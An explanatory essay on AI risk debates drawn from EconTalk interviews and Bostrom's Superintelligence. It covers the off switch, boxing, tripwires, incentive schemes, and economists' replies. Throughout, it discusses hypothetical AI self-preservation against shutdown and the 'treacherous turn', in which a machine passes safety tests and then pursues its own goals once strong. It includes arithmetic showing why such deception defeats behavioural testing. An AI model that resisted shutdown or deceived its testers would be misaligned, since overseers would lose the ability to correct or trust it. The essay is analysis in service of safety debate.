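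This answers Roberts's skeptic well, because both reasons follow from the task and don't depend on an inborn wish to live. But it is less convincing as a prediction than the paperclip example. Moving a box takes a minute, and a machine that first arranges its escape from the building makes the job longer and riskier. A machine has more reason to protect itself when its task is longer and interference is more likely, so self-preservation hardly matters for an errand but could matter considerably for a ten-year project.

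Hoel also made a point that can be used against Garfinkel, though he didn't mention Garfinkel. Evolution optimized people for spreading their genes, but they do "all sorts of other stuff on the side". Training can likewise produce aims that nobody selected for. The comparison is imperfect, since evolution had no engineers checking and correcting the results.

At the end of the hour, Hoel described finding an injured rabbit outside his door. He called an animal rescue service, then went inside and ate a pizza with pork on it. He said people may like the wildlife next door, but they will build a parking lot over it, and the animals will "never know why". Economist Writing Every Day's *EconTalk Extra on Erik Hoel* (2025) illustrates the worry with wild deer, which people treat without malice but without much regard for each animal's welfare.

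The parking lot is a better example than the paperclip factory because it doesn't require an absurd goal or a maximizer, only a machine that has projects which take up room and gives our interests little weight. An economist could reply that, by the principle of comparative advantage, trade can be profitable even with someone who is worse than you at everything, and that strong countries usually find it cheaper to buy from weak ones than to conquer them. But nobody trades with rabbits, because they have nothing to sell that is worth more than the land they live on. People could end up in the same position if machines did all work for less than it costs to feed a person. Some rabbits survive because people are fond of them, and our survival could similarly depend on what the machine values for its own sake.

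Five weeks after the Hoel episode, Roberts talked to Yudkowsky. According to the description of EconTalk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Dangers of AI* (2023), Yudkowsky "insists" that once AI becomes smarter than people, everyone on Earth will die. Hoel had said he didn't know whether the problem would arrive in five years or fifty, and had compared it to climate change. Orthogonality and instrumental convergence don't establish Yudkowsky's conclusion by themselves. His conclusion also depends on the premise that training will almost certainly fail to make a machine care about people, and Garfinkel's criticism applies to that premise.

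## Could people keep control of such a machine?

If training may fail to make a machine care about people, its makers will want another way to control it, and the obvious one is an off switch. Roberts (2014), in *EconTalk Archives, 2014*, described Bostrom as wanting people to act now, but anyone who can unplug the machine later may wonder why they shouldn't wait.

Seven weeks after the EconTalk episode, the NPR host Scott Simon asked Bostrom whether people couldn't just pull the plug or smash the hard drive (WVPE, *Experts Petition To Keep Computers On Humanity's Side*, 2015). Bostrom agreed that they can today, but he doubted that this would last. He said that people come to depend on some systems, and that it isn't clear where the off switch to the internet is. A machine as smart as a person could also anticipate what people will do and take countermeasures. He thought people have an advantage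 because "we get to make the first move", but with superintelligence they would have to get it right on the first try.

The internet is a poor comparison because it has no single owner or location, while a large AI model runs in buildings whose locations its owner knows. Dependence is still a problem, because a country that runs its hospitals and power grid on a machine can't turn it off without shutting them down too.

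*Superintelligence 13*, a guide for the LessWrong reading group on the book, quotes two skeptics. The science writer Brian Clegg liked the book but thought it neglected the simple option of cutting the power by hand, at the power station if necessary. He is right that no program runs without electricity. But someone has to recognize in time that the power should be cut, and a machine that expects this has a reason to avoid alarming anyone.

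The technology writer Kevin Kelly calls control an engineering problem. He argues that people will change the algorithms if they dislike the decisions AIs make, and he can't see what a machine would gain by making itself impossible to alter. Bostrom answers that a machine has a reason to protect its goal from changes. The rest of Kelly's argument describes how engineers have improved nearly every technology so far. That method works for AI too, as long as people notice the mistakes and survive them.

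### Limiting what it can do

Bostrom divides the control problem into two delegation problems. First, the sponsor of an AI project has to get the developers to do what the sponsor wants. Economists call this a principal-agent problem and have studied it for decades in employees, managers and contractors. Second, the developers have to get the machine to do what they want, which is a new problem.

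Bostrom considers two kinds of methods for controlling the machine. *Capability control* limits what it can do, and *motivation selection* shapes its goals. According to an article on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, either would have to be in place before the machine became superintelligent, because afterward it might be too powerful for anyone to correct.

The simplest kind of capability control is confinement, which Bostrom calls boxing. The developers cut the machine off from the outside world as far as they can. They can't isolate it completely, because a machine that affects nothing is useless, and anyone who reads its answers may act on them.

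Incentives leave the machine freer but reward it for cooperating. The developers might give it rewards that only they can issue, and design it to value immediate rewards much more than later ones. Suppose a reward loses half its value to the machine with each day of waiting. A plot that would bring a thousand times its daily reward in twenty days is then worth 1,000/2²⁰, or about a thousandth of one day's reward, so the machine shouldn't risk today's reward on it. This works only if people can judge whether the machine's work deserves the reward and can keep control of the rewards. A machine this impatient would also be very bad at any project that takes a year.

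Bostrom also discusses how a machine that suspects it is in a simulation might behave well in case the people running the simulation reward good behavior. This incentive depends entirely on what the machine believes about those people.

Developers could also limit the machine's speed, memory or information, which Bostrom calls stunting. He thinks the right level is hard to find, because a machine weak enough to be safe may be too weak to be worth building. Withholding information may also be less effective than it seems, since a machine that reasons well can infer a lot from a few facts.

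Tripwires are automatic tests that shut the machine down if they detect a warning sign, such as an ability developing faster than expected. They help only if they go off while the machine is still weak enough to stop. After a shutdown, the developers must find out what went wrong, although they may be under pressure to make a small change and start again.

The reading guide adds that most of these methods only gain time, because another, less careful developer may build an unconfined machine. But the guide also says that a confined machine might be nearly as useful as an unconfined one, or at least useful enough to help people reach a safer position. If so, the extra time could be very valuable.

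### Shaping what it wants

*Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (Danaher, 2014) lists four forms of motivation selection. One of them, direct specification, means writing down the rules or values that the machine should follow. Bostrom told NPR that programmers could already give a computer the goal of calculating as many digits of pi as possible, but that nobody knew how to give it the goal of maximizing justice or love. Rules that sound simple are also hard to get right. The economist Gans points out in *Of Homo Economicus and Superintelligence* that a very smart machine told to keep people from harm might lock them up.

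More intelligence may make a machine harder to control, because a superintelligence would have options that nobody had in mind when writing the rules. In *Ant Aligned Humans*, Conitzer imagines humans whom ants have aligned. One attempt leaves the humans unable to investigate the world scientifically. Conitzer suspects that many proposals for aligning superintelligent AI fall badly short for this kind of reason, though he says their supporters may have in mind a much smaller gap in intelligence than the one between people and ants.

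Bostrom's second form, *domesticity*, gives the machine modest aims, such as answering questions while affecting little else. "Little" is hard to define because every answer has effects. A goal that sounds limited can also justify unlimited effort, as with the order for a million paperclips.

Under indirect normativity, the programmers specify a method for finding the right values, and the machine uses it to work out what people would want. In Yudkowsky's version, the machine would act on what humanity would wish for if it knew more and had thought for longer. This avoids permanently building one group of programmers' opinions into the machine, and Bostrom finds it the most promising approach. But someone still has to choose whose wishes count and how to combine them when they conflict, and an error in the method could be as bad as an error in the values.

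Finally, augmentation starts with a mind that already has decent motives, perhaps an emulation of a human brain, and makes it more intelligent. It might lose those motives in the process. The method also doesn't help a company that builds its AI from scratch.

### The treacherous turn

Bostrom argues against relying on tests to show that a machine is safe, such as keeping it in a box, giving it realistic problems, and releasing it after enough good behavior. His main reason is the *treacherous turn*, in which a machine behaves well while it is weak and pursues its own goals once it is strong enough to succeed.

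A safe machine passes the tests because it is safe. An unsafe one that understands its position passes them too, because failing would get it shut down or changed. Probability theory puts the point exactly:

**odds of safety after a pass = odds before × (chance that a safe machine passes / chance that an unsafe one passes)**

Suppose an engineer thinks a machine is 80 percent likely to be safe, and a safe machine passes her tests 99 percent of the time. If unsafe machines don't try to hide the danger and pass only 20 percent of the time, a pass raises her confidence to about 95 percent. If they know about the tests and pass 98 percent of the time, it stays at about 80 percent. A thousand more tests of the same sort would hardly help if the machine behaves the same way in all of them.

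LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn* explains the change of behavior in economic terms. Below a certain level of power, an agent gets more by trading and cooperating than by fighting. Once it passes that level, it can take what it wants and resist attempts to shut it down, so it risks less by openly pursuing goals it may have had all along.

In one version of Bostrom's scenario, the machine deceives no one at first. Its final goal is to make its sponsor happy, and for years it does so by giving helpful answers and earning money. Then it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the pleasure centers of the sponsor's brain would work more reliably. Its earlier good behavior was sincere, in a way, but was still a poor predictor of its later behavior. Bostrom also warns that a long record of smarter machines causing fewer accidents, as with driverless cars, could persuade people that greater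 intelligence always means greater safety.

The philosopher John Danaher thinks this reasoning proves too much. In a summary written for the IEET, he compares the reasoning to *skeptical theism*. Skeptical theists reject the claim that pointless suffering is evidence against a good God, because suffering may only look pointless to minds as limited as ours. Critics object that this undermines other knowledge too. Someone who finds a bleeding child tied to a tree could no longer be sure of a duty to help, since there might be a reason beyond human understanding for the child to suffer. God might also have such a reason to lie in scripture.

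Danaher says Bostrom's argument has the same structure because it appeals to a mind much greater than ours to explain why we can't infer that an AI is benevolent from the fact that it seems so. He draws a dilemma from this. The treacherous turn may require such radical doubt about learning from experience with AI that we should reject the idea. Or Bostrom may be right, in which case we should be far more suspicious of every AI project and seriously consider shutting them all down.

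In the original paper, Danaher suggested that IBM's Watson, the program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, might already be playing dumb. The AI researcher Kaj Sotala told him this was unfair, because people know a lot about how such systems work. Danaher conceded the point about existing systems but still thought nobody would know what signs to look for in a more advanced one.

Sotala's criticism suggests the best reply to the whole objection. Engineers can inspect a program in ways that nobody can inspect God. They can study how it was trained, compare it with weaker versions, and try to read its internal states. Bostrom's doubt is also much narrower than the skeptical theist's. It concerns only agents that know someone is judging them and gain by passing, and people already deal with many of these. A bank, for example, counts the money instead of taking a cashier's good manners as proof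 of honesty, but it still trusts experience about everything else.

The other half of Danaher's dilemma is harder to escape. If developers can't yet identify a machine's goals by inspecting it internally, and can learn little about them from its behavior, they have a good reason to hold off on building much stronger machines. How much they can learn from behavior depends on how suddenly machines become able to deceive. A machine that gets smarter gradually should pass through a stage where it tries to mislead people and does it badly. Bostrom would reply that if developers correct every failure they can see, eventually only the hidden ones may remain.

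### The economists' answer

In late 2015, Gans commented on a talk by Bostrom at the University of Toronto, where Gans teaches. He found *Superintelligence* very familiar because, he wrote, to an economist it is basically a book about regulation, "its difficulties and unintended consequences". Boxing, or confining the machine, fails for the same reason many regulations do, which is that someone always has the power to lift the restriction.

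He was less worried than Bostrom, though. Superintelligent machines would fit economic theory's assumption of rationality rather well, even though critics have long complained that no real person is that rational. Gans argues that if such machines have varied preferences, need physical resources, and face some limit on their abilities, they will constrain one another. General equilibrium theory, which describes how all markets settle at once, then predicts an outcome that is Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody can gain unless someone else loses.

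That is less comforting than it sounds, because an outcome in which machines own everything and people starve can be Pareto optimal if feeding people would leave the machines worse off. Gans recognizes this and says the market did not save horses because they could not own property. He therefore wants to protect human property, keep machines from owning physical things, forbid them to use violence, and build institutions through which AIs check other AIs. But the theory he relies on assumes property rights, and the control problem is partly about who could enforce them. If a single machine gains a decisive lead, it will have no rivals to check it.

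According to the reading guide, Robin Hanson also trusts institutions more than values. He argues that you trust your neighbors because you live under the same laws, and that you don't need to know whether they share your values. This works among people of roughly equal strength, but whether it would work for people living among much stronger machines depends on whether the machines must respect human rights to keep peace among themselves.

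Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, uses a simple model to ask what a powerful and greedy machine would do if nobody had managed to align it. He finds that it would refrain from taking everything under "surprisingly weak conditions". One of his reasons is what economists call an encompassing interest. A bandit who rules a village, unlike one passing through, doesn't take all he can, because he wants a harvest next year as well.

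As an invented example, suppose villagers produce 100 units if they keep everything, and proportionally less as the ruler takes a larger share *t*. The ruler collects 100 × *t* × (1 − *t*), which peaks at 25 units when the share is one half. So a selfish ruler leaves the villagers half of what they grow. But if the ruler could get 30 units from the same land without them, the ruler would gain more by clearing the village. A superintelligence might well be in that position.

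### Roberts asks what to do

After Hoel and Yudkowsky alarmed his listeners in the spring of 2023, Roberts turned to remedies in a May interview with Tyler Cowen. According to EconTalk's summary, which Cowen reprinted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, Cowen argues that people worried about AI need to make a more convincing case and are too willing to "reduce freedom and empower the state" over a risk that is far from certain.

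This is a natural position for readers of Hayek. Officials who license computing power would have to guess which projects are dangerous and which would cure diseases, and they would keep the power even if they guessed badly. But Cowen's objection applies to some remedies much more than others. In his book, Bostrom calls for a good deal of research on how to give a machine the right values, and that research takes away nobody's freedom. A worldwide ban on training large models would need inspectors in every country that has data centers, so it would need a stronger justification.

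In August Roberts heard the other side from Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI. Mowshowitz expected things to end very badly unless people took serious action. He thought so many clever people disagreed because they treat public debate as a single dial that turns toward more technological progress or less. Someone who thinks society already blocks too much housing and nuclear power would then resist any argument for slowing AI, since it seems to turn the dial toward less progress.

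Mowshowitz's theory may well explain some of the resistance, but it doesn't show that the resistance is mistaken. Cowen could accept the theory completely and still ask for better evidence. The theory does help separate AI from the other cases. A person can want more apartments and reactors and still think it's bad to build a machine nobody can correct.

### Halting and waiting

Bostrom did not expect people to stop building AI. In Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, he calls the question of whether to stop "somewhat idle", because there are strong incentives to advance in many fields at once and many people around the world work in them.

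A single company could still pause its own work. If it built a central system that ended any training run within a minute of an order, it would show that people could halt a large system quickly.

But the minute would begin when someone gave the order, so people or monitors would still have to notice that something was wrong. The system would also cover only the jobs it was connected to. And Bostrom always agreed that people could stop a model that doesn't resist, so we couldn't learn much from doing that about a machine able to plan against being stopped.

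The company could also wait before training its next model. In one respect, this would be a better precaution than an off switch, because a model can't resist before it exists.

The incentives Bostrom described would limit how long a company could wait. A few weeks might be enough to fix a known security weakness, but nobody knows how long it would take to learn to determine a machine's goals reliably. A company that waited for that would have to persuade its competitors to wait too.
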